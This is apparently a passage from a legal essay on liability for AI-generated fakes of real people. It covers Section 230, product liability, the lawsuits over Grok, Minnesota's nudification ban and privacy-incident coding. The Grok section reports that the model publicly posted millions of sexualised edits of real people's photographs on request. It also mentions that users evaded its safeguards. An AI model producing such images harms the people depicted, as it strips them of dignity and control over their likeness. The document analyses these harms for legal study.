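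China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, departs further from the American model. It devotes a book to personality rights, which belong to every person and which nobody can give up, transfer or inherit. People can still license the use of their name or image. The Code forbids infringing someone's likeness by forging it with information technology, and forbids making or using a person's image without consent, subject to listed exceptions. The rules on likeness also apply to voices as far as they fit. China's earlier law prohibited using a person's portrait for profit. The Code dropped the profit condition, a change that Goodyear recommends to American courts.

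The colleague in Case A would have a claim under these rules as soon as the man made the picture. The narrator would have a strong claim even if the advertiser had bought the recordings from her publisher. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court decided a case in which a media company had given recordings of a voice actor to a software developer, which used them to build a text-to-speech voice. The company owned the copyright in the recordings, but the court held that this did not include permission to clone the voice, and it awarded the actor 250,000 yuan, about $35,000. An American court might well have treated the copyright owner's consent as enough, depending on the contract.

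The Code's exceptions include news reporting, teaching and uses in the public interest, but not satire. American courts would not accept a ban on making images of people that gave satire so little protection. The Chinese rules on licences would be easier to borrow because they restrict contracts, not speech. A person who has licensed their likeness for a fixed term can end the agreement early for a legitimate reason, after reasonable notice, and courts must resolve doubts about the licence's meaning in that person's favour. Under these rules, Rothman's singer could end her licence before she turned thirty.

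## Whether the user, the model's maker or the host is responsible

The torts and most of the statutes described so far assume a single wrongdoer, such as a newspaper or an advertiser, who makes a false picture or recording on purpose and then shows it to people. A generated picture usually involves two or three parties: the user who requested it, the company whose model made it and the site that hosted it. Each of them may fail to meet some requirement of a claim.

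### Three parts in one picture

Suppose that the man in Case A leaves off the label and posts the nude of his colleague on a public website.

| Party | What it did | What it knew | Closest claims | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | Chose her photograph, ordered the nude and posted it | That the picture was false and she had not agreed | False light, defamation, emotional distress | Finding him and getting him to pay |
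| The app company | Supplied the program that made the nude | That its app undresses people, but nothing about her | Appropriation, product liability | It had no intention towards her and gained little from her in particular |
| The website | Stored and displayed the picture | Nothing until she complained | False light, defamation | Section 230 |

The man is easy to classify. The app company earned the money, but nobody there has heard of her. The company does know that every nude the app makes from a clothed photograph is false, whereas a chatbot's maker can plausibly deny knowing that a particular answer was false, because most of its answers are true. A false light claim against the app company still fails because it sent the picture only to the man, which isn't wide publication.

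Tort law also lets a victim sue someone who knowingly gave a wrongdoer substantial help. The Supreme Court applied that rule cautiously in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), rejecting a claim that social networks had aided a terrorist attack by failing to keep the group's supporters off their services. The maker of a general image editor could rely on that decision. The maker of an app that only undresses people in images has a weaker defence, but the colleague would still have to persuade a court that the maker's general knowledge of what its customers do is enough.

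*Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) argues that suing users is futile because victims can rarely identify them and most users could not pay. Even identifying the user may not help much when there are many victims, because few individuals could compensate them all. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) recounts the testimony of three women whose trusted friend had nudified pictures of them and dozens of others. One of the three missed two months of work and went into debt.

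The roles are divided differently in the other cases. In Case B, the advertiser was both user and publisher, so the narrator can sue a solvent defendant who acted on purpose. In Case C, the user asked an honest question and was the audience for the answer, so the chatbot's maker is the only possible wrongdoer.

### How Section 230 works

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, after a New York court treated an online service as the publisher of its users' posts because it removed some of them. Congress wanted services to be able to moderate without becoming liable for whatever they missed. A defendant is protected if it meets four conditions.

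1. It provides or uses an online service. Websites, apps and chatbots nearly always qualify. A radio broadcast does not, so the stations that carried the mattress commercial in Case B have no such shield.
2. The claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the material. Defamation, false light and disclosure claims do this. A claim about a dangerous design may not. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a car travelling at more than 100 miles an hour, because the claim concerned the feature and not anything a user had posted.
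3. Somebody else provided the material. Anyone responsible for creating or developing it, even in part, counts as a provider of it.
4. No exception applies. The main exceptions cover federal criminal law and intellectual property.

The website in Case A satisfies all four, and a complaint from the colleague would not change that. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted advertisements for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the posts, received death threats and complained to the company. He said it was slow to remove the posts, but the appeals court ruled for the company. Unless a federal rule requires removal, as the Take It Down Act's 48-hour rule does for the material it covers, the colleague can only ask the website to take the material down.

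#### Does a company provide what its model generates?

The man supplied a photograph and a command, but the program generated the naked body that the colleague complains about. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website helps develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. By that test, the app company is a provider of the image. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, remarking that a program that writes poetry goes beyond choosing or sorting other people's content.

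The companies can answer that a model is a neutral tool, like a word processor, whose maker is not responsible for a libel that someone types on it. The *Roommates* court did protect neutral tools, even when people misuse them. xAI, the maker of Grok, has made this argument in court, describing its output as "images and videos that users create". But anyone partly responsible for material is still a provider of it, so a picture can have two providers. The man's request for a nude makes him responsible for it but does not reduce the company's responsibility.

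The neutral-tool answer is more convincing when the user supplies the harmful content. If someone writes a false accusation and asks a chatbot to correct the spelling, the program adds nothing that makes the accusation defamatory. The answer is least convincing in Case C, where the user asked about a roofer and the program supplied the conviction.

The site is in a stronger legal position than the model's maker unless the two are closely connected. When Grok alters a picture on the social network X, the result appears under Grok's own account, and X Corp. could argue that a separate company, xAI, provided it. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, anticipated that argument when she sued both companies on November 18, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she alleges that X built Grok into its platform as one of its own features.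 She also argues that a prompt is "a request for material; it is not the material itself".

#### Is the right of publicity intellectual property?

Section 230 does not limit laws on intellectual property. Two federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether state publicity laws count as intellectual property laws for this purpose.

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), an adult magazine sued a web host and a payment company that served sites displaying its stolen pictures. The models had assigned their publicity rights to the magazine, so it added a state publicity claim. That claim failed because the Ninth Circuit read Section 230's exception for intellectual property law as covering only federal law, such as copyright and trademark. State laws vary widely, and the judges thought exposing online services to all of them would defeat Congress's purpose.

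In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the Third Circuit allowed Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia television newsreader, to pursue a claim against Facebook under Pennsylvania's publicity statute. A shop's security camera had photographed her without her knowledge, and the picture appeared in online advertisements, including one on Facebook for a dating service. Section 230 does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property", and the court held, by two votes to one, that this phrase covers state as well as federal law. The majority compared the statute to trademark law, since both protect the commercial value of an identity, and confined its ruling to Pennsylvania's statute.

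If the mattress commercial had also run on a video site, the narrator might be able to sue the site in Philadelphia but not in San Francisco. *Hepp* does not help the colleague, because Pennsylvania's statute requires a name or likeness with commercial value. Plaintiffs who call the same claim "appropriation" may also be unable to rely on *Hepp*, since a claim for injured feelings looks less like property. For the same reason, Goodyear's proposal to put dignity back at the centre of the right of publicity would make the right harder to fit within the exception.

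### Treating a model as a defective product

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues want victims to use product liability to sue the companies that build image models. They argue that these companies profit from the technology, bear none of its costs and are best placed to add safeguards. They also think Section 230 does not protect these companies.

In an ordinary design-defect case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant supplied a product with a defective design and that the defect injured her. Courts often judge the design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. The defendant's intentions don't matter. A car maker is liable for a badly placed fuel tank even though it never meant to burn anyone, so it would not matter that the app company had never heard of the colleague.

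Gordon-Tapiero et al. argue that the defect is a design that makes it easy to produce sexual fakes of identifiable people anonymously and without a trace. They would let a victim claim either compensation for her injury or the company's gains. The second remedy would help people like the colleague, whose injury is real but hard to value in money. The theory probably wouldn't cover political fakes, because the First Amendment protects political speech more strongly. However, they expect safeguards against sexual fakes to make political ones harder to produce as well.

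The oldest of several objections is that product liability concerns things, not ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the book's contents as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims about defects in a chatbot app rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. A claim over the lack of a filter also concerns a defect in the product, but a company can still argue that a picture is expression and that a jury condemning the design is really condemning the picture.

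Product liability also developed around physical injuries, and courts are wary of awarding damages for distress alone. The nude has not physically injured the colleague. Companies can also argue that the user's deliberate misuse, not the design, caused the harm. That argument is weak where the misuse is foreseeable, and making nudes is the intended use of a nudification app. The argument is stronger for a general model that somebody has modified.

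Models that anyone can download are the hardest case, since a user can remove the safeguards. The law firm Lieff Cabraser has amended a class complaint on behalf of child victims to add Stability AI as a defendant, because other companies allegedly built nudify apps on its downloadable models. If a court holds the original developer liable, it will have to decide how far a company must guard against changes it cannot control. If it doesn't, the only defendant left may be an app company that disappears when the victim sues.

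### The suits over Grok

From December 24, 2025, any X user could tag Grok's account under someone else's photograph and ask for a change, and the account posted the result publicly. Under this design, xAI supplied the model, made the picture and published it, roles that are separate in Case A. Estimates of the number of sexualised images Grok produced over nine to eleven days range from 1.8 million to about 3 million.

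Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in a California federal court on January 23, began with one plaintiff, a South Carolina woman who posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on January 2. The next morning she found that Grok had posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini, with nothing to indicate that it was fake. X at first refused to take it down, then removed it on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it. She lost about five hours' pay.

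Four plaintiffs are now suing under pseudonyms. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) describes the others. One is a man who had posted a shirtless photograph. Another, who apparently doesn't use X, alleges that her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child.

Al-Khatahtbeh's suit concerns a photograph in which she wore a fur coat and a hijab. She alleges that Grok's account posted altered versions showing her in bikinis and lingerie, one without the hijab, and others with a slur written on her forehead. She says that when she reported them, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else.

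| Claim | Class action, as first filed | Al-Khatahtbeh | A privacy tort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Intrusion | Yes | No | Yes |
| California's publicity statute | Yes | No | No, but closely related to appropriation |
| Right to privacy in California's constitution | Yes | No | No, a separate constitutional claim |
| Defamation | Yes | No | No |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Yes | Yes | No |
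| Defective design | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manufacturing defect | Yes, as an alternative | No | No |
| Failure to warn | No | Yes | No |
| Negligence | One claim | Three claims | No |
| Public nuisance | Yes | No | No |
| Unfair competition | Yes | No | No |
| California's statute on sexually explicit images | No | Yes | No |

Only two of the eleven claims in the class action are privacy torts, and both are difficult. On appropriation, the lawyers argue that xAI used the women's likenesses to sell Grok. This resembles the argument the American Express cardholders lost, because Grok's value does not depend on any one woman's face. The lawyers' best evidence is that on January 8 xAI restricted image editing on X to paying subscribers, and Grok began answering requests to undress women with a link to the payment page. But Grok altered the first plaintiff's photograph five days earlier, when the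 feature was free. Her lawyers reasonably call that period a free trial, but profit from a free trial is harder to trace to her.

The intrusion claim has the same flaw as the colleague's, since the woman had published the photograph. Her lawyers describe the private matter as her control over whether sexualised images of her exist, which would bring intrusion close to Keren-Paz's account of English law.

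The lawyers left out false light, although it fits rather well because the picture was public, unlabelled and false. Perhaps they thought it added nothing to defamation, since California courts often treat the two claims as duplicates when they rest on the same statement. Fault is the harder element to prove in both, as it is with chatbots' false answers. On fault, the lawyers argue that xAI designed Grok to produce "spicy" content and did not stop after the results became obvious. Starbuck uses the same reasoning against Google.

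The product claims are more detailed. The plaintiffs' lawyers list precautions that they say competitors take: removing sexual material from training data, hiring outsiders to attack the system before release, blocking certain requests and checking each picture before anyone sees it. They also quote xAI's published instructions to Grok, which impose "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless other instructions do. Evidence of those precautions could fill a gap that the judge found in *Walters*, where the plaintiff offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done.

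Al-Khatahtbeh pleaded no privacy tort. Her first claim relies on a California statute, under which she seeks $1,500 to $50,000 for each violation, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. A court may have to decide whether a bikini makes a picture sexually explicit. For a woman who covers her hair in public, being shown without her hijab may be the worse exposure, and a definition based on nudity will not cover it.

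#### Where the cases stand

So far the class action has produced rulings on procedure. In July 2026 the judge let the plaintiffs keep their pseudonyms because their fears of retaliation were reasonable (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). In September he refused to pause the case or send it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). xAI had relied on X's terms of service, which send disputes to a federal district in northern Texas, and said that the three plaintiffs who use X had clicked a "Got it" button. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had not proved which plaintiff saw which screen.

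Such terms matter to classification because a victim's ordinary use of a social network can decide which court hears her claims, and so which precedents apply. Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January 2026. She alleges that Grok made sexual images of her, including one in a bikini covered with swastikas, which she found especially abusive as a Jewish woman, and that the images multiplied as she spoke out (Fortune (2026)). xAI quickly filed a separate suit against her in Texas over the Texas clause, which she has called "jurisdictional bullying". In January a New York federal judge denied her emergency relief and asked why her case shouldn't go to Texas (Mealey's' *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026)). In July a New York federal judge refused to delay the transfer to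 Texas of what appears to be the same case (Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026)).

State governments have also sued. On November 23, 2026, two Democratic state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies, alleging that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). A state has more money and staff than a single victim and can seek orders that protect everyone. But states are not exempt from Section 230, because its criminal-law exception covers only federal crimes.

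xAI meanwhile blames its users, and has begun suing those it accuses of evading Grok's safeguards. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) makes fun of the timing, as its title suggests. Suno blames its users in much the same way when musicians object to songs made from their names. The user is plainly a wrongdoer in these cases, but a jury can find both at fault. Musk's SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims, so it evidently doesn't expect the users to pay for everything.

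### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

The Minnesota Legislature avoided most of these difficulties by making it unlawful to supply the tool. Its *H.F.No. 1606*, which took effect on August 1, 2026, prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from letting users nudify a picture with it or nudifying one for them. The law also bans advertising such a service. To "nudify" is to alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part not shown in the original, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to the identifiable individual.

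A victim can claim up to three times her actual damages, including for mental anguish, as well as punitive damages and attorney's fees. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. An exemption covers software that requires substantial skill from the user, which presumably protects traditional photo-editing software.

The app in Case A would violate this law as soon as it produced the picture. The colleague would not need to prove that anyone else saw the picture, profited from it or meant to harm her. The words "AI fake" would probably not protect the company, since the man added them to a picture that was already realistic. He would not be liable under this law, which applies to whoever owns or controls the tool.

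#### What the law covers

Minnesota's nudification law has no exception for consent. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) points out that it could penalise a company whose customer edits a photograph of himself and likes the result. Mike Masnick, its author, adds that the state's Supreme Court had shown legislators how to draft such a law. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the court upheld a ban on sharing intimate images, partly because the ban applied only when the person depicted had not consented. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an early version of the nudification bill but opposed the final one.

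The definition of "intimate part" comes from Minnesota's criminal code, where it includes the inner thigh, the buttocks and the breast "of a human being", man or woman. xAI could therefore warn that the law might cover pictures of shirtless men and people in swimwear, such as a generated picture of two governors, J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. It also calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion (TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026)). The sumo example is not very convincing, because a reasonable viewer may not believe that the governors posed for the picture or that the bodies are theirs. The objection about consent is sound, but legislators could resolve it by adding one sentence to the law.

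#### xAI's challenge

xAI sued on free-speech grounds three days before the law took effect, though the governor had signed it in May. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it on July 31 and again on September 4, largely because the company had waited so long. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). The US Justice Department had supported xAI (Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026)).

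The Eighth Circuit then suspended the law on October 2 while the company's appeal continues (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)), so victims in Minnesota cannot rely on it for now. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026)), so it does not show which of the criticisms the judges accepted.

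The state mainly argues that it is regulating a tool, as a law against lock picks would, and not speech. It adds that xAI has no speech of its own at stake, because by the company's account the users create the images. xAI replies that the law restricts content because whether it applies depends on what a picture shows. That seems to describe the law correctly, since nobody can tell whether a company has broken it without looking at the picture. A court could still uphold the law if it is narrow enough, so the missing consent exception is also important here.

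Minnesota's argument that users create the images could hurt the women suing in California. If users are the only creators, xAI can claim Section 230's protection against the women's defamation claims, and Minnesota's law expressly leaves that protection intact. The state's lawyers rely on *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit used Section 230 to protect a website whose features had connected a user with a drug dealer. But if xAI claims the images as its own speech, it can hardly tell the California judge that somebody else provided them.

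## Coding incidents with Solove's taxonomy

Researchers and people who run incident databases want to sort hundreds of incidents by the same rules so that they can count and compare them, including those that would never reach a court. Solove's sixteen privacy problems suit this work better than the privacy torts because the coder, who assigns incidents to categories, doesn't have to decide whether a plaintiff could win. A coder using the torts would have to write "no claim" beside most fakes that only a few people saw.

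### Coding Cases A, B and C

A coder should give each act its own code and record the victim's injuries in a separate column. In Case A, the colleague now dreads going to work, which is an injury. Intrusion, in Solove's sense, includes disturbing someone's daily life, but if coders used it for effects like her dread, it would soon apply to nearly every incident, because most victims' daily lives suffer.

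| Act | Solove's category | Result in tort |
|---|---|---|
| A: feeding the colleague's photograph to the app | Secondary use | No privacy tort fits |
| A: making the nude and showing it to two friends | Appropriation; also exposure, if an invented body counts | Appropriation is possible; the other three privacy torts fail |
| B: cloning the narrator's voice from audiobooks | Secondary use; exclusion, since she had no notice or say | No privacy tort clearly fits |
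| B: broadcasting the commercial | Appropriation; also distortion, if listeners think she agreed | Appropriation or the right of publicity, depending on the state |
| C: telling a user that the contractor has a fraud conviction | Distortion | All four privacy torts fail; defamation is possible if he can prove fault |

The difference between distortion and false light is clearest in Case C, where one person read one false answer. A coder can classify that answer as distortion, which requires neither a large audience nor a careless speaker, but a false light claim fails.

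Solove's categories are so easy to satisfy that assigning an incident to one doesn't show that anyone did wrong. The satirical video of the contractor tiling a roof with gold bars uses his identity for someone else's purposes, so a coder would label it appropriation, like the mattress commercial. Solove accepts that the law may have good reasons to leave a problem alone, so the number of appropriations in a database shouldn't be read as the number of wrongs. Counting wrongs would require more columns, such as consent and the result of any lawsuit.

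### A study of 321 incidents

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, wanted to know what AI had changed about privacy risks. They used Solove's list as a baseline because it predates modern AI.

The incidents came from the AIAAIC repository, a public database of AI controversies that journalists curate. In August 2023 it held 1,049 entries, 364 with a privacy tag. Two coders read the material behind each tagged entry and kept 310. They dropped 21 that did not involve AI and 33 that raised an issue other than privacy, such as bias, inaccuracy or copyright.

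To test the tags, the coders read a random tenth of the untagged entries. Eleven of those 69 entries involved a privacy risk, which brought the total to 321. None of the eleven showed a kind of risk missing from the tagged entries, so the coders concluded that they had found enough incidents to settle their categories. The counts are less certain, because if the same 16 percent holds for all 685 untagged entries, the study left out roughly 100 privacy incidents.

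Lee and colleagues wrote their codebook, the definitions that coders follow, by applying Solove's categories to 132 incidents and adjusting the wording as they went. A second coder learned the codebook, coded the same incidents independently and discussed every disagreement with the first coder. The two then tested themselves on 65 new incidents, and one of them coded the remaining 124 alone.

Coders could give an incident several labels. The counts below add up to 820, or about two and a half labels for each incident.

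| Risk | Incidents | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 160 | Worsened 154, left 6 unchanged |
| Surveillance | 150 | Worsened 134, left 16 unchanged |
| Exclusion | 149 | Worsened 73, left 76 unchanged |
| Identification | 124 | Created new forms |
| Aggregation | 49 | Created new forms |
| Disclosure | 45 | Created 14, worsened 14, left 17 unchanged |
| Secondary use | 39 | Worsened 33, left 6 unchanged |
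| Physiognomy | 27 | Created the category |
| Increased accessibility | 23 | Worsened |
| Distortion, including appropriation | 20 | Created new forms |
| Exposure | 17 | Created new forms |
| Insecurity | 17 | Worsened 5, left 12 unchanged |

AI "created" a risk if it was a fundamental cause of that risk, and "worsened" a risk if the cause lay elsewhere but AI increased the risk's scale, scope, frequency or intensity. By these definitions, AI created or worsened a risk in 298 of the 321 incidents, about 93 percent.

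That figure is less reliable than it looks. The coders measured their agreement on the twelve risks, but they judged AI's effect by discussing each incident together. Their distinction between risks that AI created and risks that it worsened is also debatable. They treat sexual deepfakes as a form of exposure that AI created, but in 1968 Nimmer was already discussing faces placed on other people's naked bodies, and in 2004 Iowa's courts dealt with such a photograph. It would be at least as accurate to say that AI worsened this form of exposure.

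#### From sixteen categories to twelve

Lee and colleagues found no incidents of interrogation, blackmail, breach of confidentiality or decisional interference, so they left those four categories out. They merged appropriation into distortion because the two always appeared together in the incidents they coded.

They added one category, physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from the face or body. It covers AI meant to infer someone's personality, feelings or social traits from physical features. One model supposedly told gay from straight people by their photographs. Insurers and lenders used a system that supposedly detected deceptive customers by their voices. Solove's nearest category is aggregation, but they kept the two apart because aggregation combines facts that people can partly control, such as what they buy, whereas nobody chooses their face. Inferences from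 physical features are also unsound. The new category doesn't help with Cases A to C, because nobody in them tried to read a person's character from a face or voice.

Sexual deepfakes counted as exposure. Ten of the 17 exposure incidents involved images that AI had generated, altered or reconstructed, including nudified photographs, faces swapped into pornographic videos and censored genitals that a program had made visible. The other seven concerned sensitive facts that software had inferred, so the exposure count doesn't give the number of sexual deepfakes. In one of the seven, a period-tracking app allegedly told Facebook about its users' cycles and their plans to become pregnant.

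The body in a nudified picture is invented, so classifying the picture as exposure makes sense only if the humiliation matters more than the truth, as Nimmer thought. In his 2026 article, Solove describes many deepfakes as distortion and deepfakes generally as appropriation, but he adds that they might not fit precisely into any one category.

The merged category of appropriation and distortion no longer works well. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that one could in theory occur without the other, and this now happens with labelled fakes. The nude with "AI fake" printed across it appropriates the colleague's face without misleading the two friends. Using the merged category, a coder would have to call the picture a distortion, which it isn't, or record only the exposure. The merged category can also hide a victim. In one of the distortion incidents, people used a voice generator to make celebrities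 appear to utter racist remarks about Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. They appropriated the celebrities' voices and insulted Ocasio-Cortez, but a single label doesn't show that the two harms fell on different people.

### A taxonomy of likeness harms

Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, sort injuries instead of problems. They reviewed research on deepfakes and other online harms and formed seven groups:

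- damage to reputation, with its financial and political effects
- sexual harm
- child sexual abuse imagery
- threats to security, such as extortion and fraud
- misrepresentation of a person's culture or identity
- misinformation and loss of trust in images
- illocutionary harm, which forces someone to speak when they would rather not

Rini and Cohen introduced the idea of illocutionary harm to describe public figures forced to deny something that never happened. Bariach and colleagues extend it to private people who have to ask one website after another to remove a picture. Solove's taxonomy has no obvious category for that burden.

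Bariach and colleagues' groups cover only images, so they leave out the narrator's cloned voice and the contractor's invented conviction. The nude in Case A is a sexual harm. Without its label, it could also damage the reputation of the woman it depicts, and Bariach and colleagues accept that one nude can cause both harms.

They also suggest recording where the likeness came from and whether the harm begins when someone makes the image or only when someone shares it. They think most harms need sharing, with some sexual harms and child abuse imagery among the exceptions. On the source of the likeness, they call a model "indexically sufficient" for a person if it learned enough in training to depict that person on request. A nudification app doesn't need pictures of the colleague in its training data, because the user supplies her photograph. A company can limit its own model's ability to draw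 a celebrity by removing pictures of that person from the training data, but that wouldn't protect the colleague.

Bariach and colleagues drew their harms from published research, so some may be rare or hypothetical, and they ask other researchers to check which ones occur. Lee and colleagues could count only what reporters had noticed, so they may have missed real harms. They found no blackmail, but Bariach and colleagues cite a 2023 FBI warning about criminals altering ordinary photographs to extort the people in them. A category may therefore be empty in an incident database only because victims did not come forward.

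Neither taxonomy has a clear successor. *Privacy in the Age of AI* (2025) lists 19 data-privacy risks in four groups, but it draws them from 45 published studies, not from incidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) codes real incidents, but of every kind, not just privacy. In comparing earlier work, it lists 321 incidents for Lee and colleagues' taxonomy and 39 and 41 for the taxonomies of two general incident databases. Veitch and colleagues' study is more recent, but it excludes misinformation, so Case C would not qualify. For fakes of real people, a researcher would still do best to start from Lee and colleagues' codebook and separate appropriation from distortion again.

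### One picture, three labels

If the man in Case A posted the nude without the words "AI fake", the picture would count as exposure because it seems to show her naked body, distortion because viewers would believe it, and appropriation because he used her face for his own purposes. All three labels would be right, which makes it hard for coders to be consistent.

If a database needs shares that add up to 100 percent, each incident can have only one label, and coders need an order of priority before they start. One workable order is:

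1. Exposure, if the output shows an identifiable person naked or in a sexual act, whether or not the body is real.
2. Appropriation, if someone used the person's identity to sell something or attract an audience.
3. Distortion, if the output gives a false account of the person that its audience might believe.
4. Appropriation, for any other use of the person's identity.

Under this order, Case A is coded as exposure, Case B as appropriation and Case C as distortion. This loses detail. A nude labeled "AI fake" gets the same code as an unlabeled one, even though the label changes what viewers believe, so the data can't be used to study whether such labels help. The order also affects the totals. If distortion came before appropriation, the mattress commercial would be coded as distortion, because listeners may wrongly think the narrator agreed to it.

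A coder who applies multiple labels answers a separate yes-or-no question for each category and notes the fact behind every yes. For distortion, the coder might ask whether the content is false and whether anyone in its actual audience could have believed it. This method keeps the detail but has drawbacks. Almost every fake uses someone's identity, so the appropriation label would apply to nearly all of them and distinguish very little. Incidents with long news coverage also tend to collect more labels than briefly reported ones because the coder has more facts to work with. The list of labels doesn't show what the victim mainly objected to.

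Recording every label and marking one as primary, using the order above, avoids most of these losses for little extra work. The number of victims needs its own column either way, because a database with one entry per news story might otherwise give Grok's millions of sexualised images the same weight as one altered photograph.

### Do two coders agree?

Rules like these are useful only if different people who follow them reach the same answer. Suppose two coders label the same 100 incidents as either exposure or distortion, and each coder labels 60 as exposure and 40 as distortion.

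| | Coder 2: exposure | Coder 2: distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: exposure | 50 | 10 |
| Coder 1: distortion | 10 | 30 |

They agree on 80 incidents. That sounds good, but two people who handed out labels at random in the same proportions would often agree too. Both would pick exposure in 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the incidents and distortion in 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.52. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the coders covered:

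κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 / 0.48 ≈ 0.58

Kappa is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. By a common rule of thumb, 0.58 is moderate agreement, but the true number of exposures could still be anywhere from 50 to 70, depending on who is right about the 20 disputed incidents. To pass 0.8 with the same split of labels, the coders would have to agree on more than 90 incidents.

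They should read the 20 disputed incidents before publishing anything. If most are fake nudes, a priority rule will settle them and kappa will rise. The higher score wouldn't show that the rule is sensible, because two coders will also agree if they carefully follow a silly rule.

When an incident can have several labels, researchers calculate kappa separately for each category, treating it as a yes-or-no question. Lee and colleagues did this with their 65 test incidents. The average kappa was 0.94, with scores ranging from 0.84 for secondary use to a perfect 1 for exposure and distortion.

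The perfect scores rest on very few examples. Exposure appeared in 17 of the 321 incidents, so the test set probably contained three or four of them. If one coder had marked four incidents as exposure and the other had marked only three of those four, kappa for exposure would have been about 0.85. Merging appropriation into distortion also meant that the coders didn't have to choose between the two, which may be the hardest choice in coding fakes.

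### Which incidents belong in the database?

Coders have to decide which incidents to include before they label them. Angel and Calo (2024), in *Distinguishing Privacy Law*, argue that Solove's taxonomy can't guide this decision because it has no test for what is not a privacy problem. One of their examples is a renter who lost an apartment because a screening company had mixed other women's criminal records into hers. Privacy scholars would readily discuss her case but would think it odd to discuss a fake screenshot of a CNN headline saying that climate change is seasonal. Both involve false information, and Angel and Calo say that nobody can explain why scholars treat them differently.

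Angel and Calo also object that Solove's reliance on social recognition makes his list depend on who is talking about a harm. The law professor Arthur Miller warned in the early 1970s that computers might help people manipulate others, but manipulation was not on Solove's 2006 list. Citron and Solove included it in their 2022 typology of harms, after many more scholars had taken it up. Angel and Calo also fear that judges will take a harm less seriously once it is labeled a privacy harm. They think such a broad category hides conflicts, as when the police must invade a suspected stalker's privacy to protect the victim's.

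Under a narrower proposed test, a privacy problem must involve an observation that exposes people to an unbalanced information relationship and leaves them vulnerable or powerless.

Solove replies that a concept can have boundaries even if they are blurred. He borrows an example from Herman Melville, that nobody can say where violet ends and orange begins in a rainbow, though everyone can tell them apart. New problems can be added to the list by analogy with old ones, much as judges extend precedents. He adds that Angel and Calo never name a category he should remove, and that their own test is vague because they don't define "observation". If the word means watching people, the test leaves out the disclosure of secrets. It also leaves out deepfakes, which he would include because, like other privacy problems, they cause embarrassment, damage reputations and take away control.

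Solove is right about fakes, because a database built on Angel and Calo's test would leave out most of the incidents it needed. The chatbot in Case C observed nothing about the contractor, and the advertiser in Case B only listened to audiobooks that anyone could buy. Angel and Calo could fairly answer that the contractor doesn't need privacy law, because he can sue for defamation. Solove worries that problems not classed as privacy problems get no attention elsewhere, but this argument is weak for libel, which courts punished long before anyone proposed a right to privacy.

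The objection about conflicting values hardly affects coding, because a coder records problems without weighing them against each other. The missing test for exclusion matters much more, because the number of incidents in the set is the denominator of every percentage. Lee and colleagues' figure of 93 percent depends partly on their decision to drop 33 tagged entries that they judged not to be about privacy. A different team might have kept a chatbot's false statement about a named person as distortion or excluded it as mere inaccuracy. Solove's rainbow is enough for a judge, who can spend pages on one borderline case, but a coder with 1,049 entries has to mark each one in or out.

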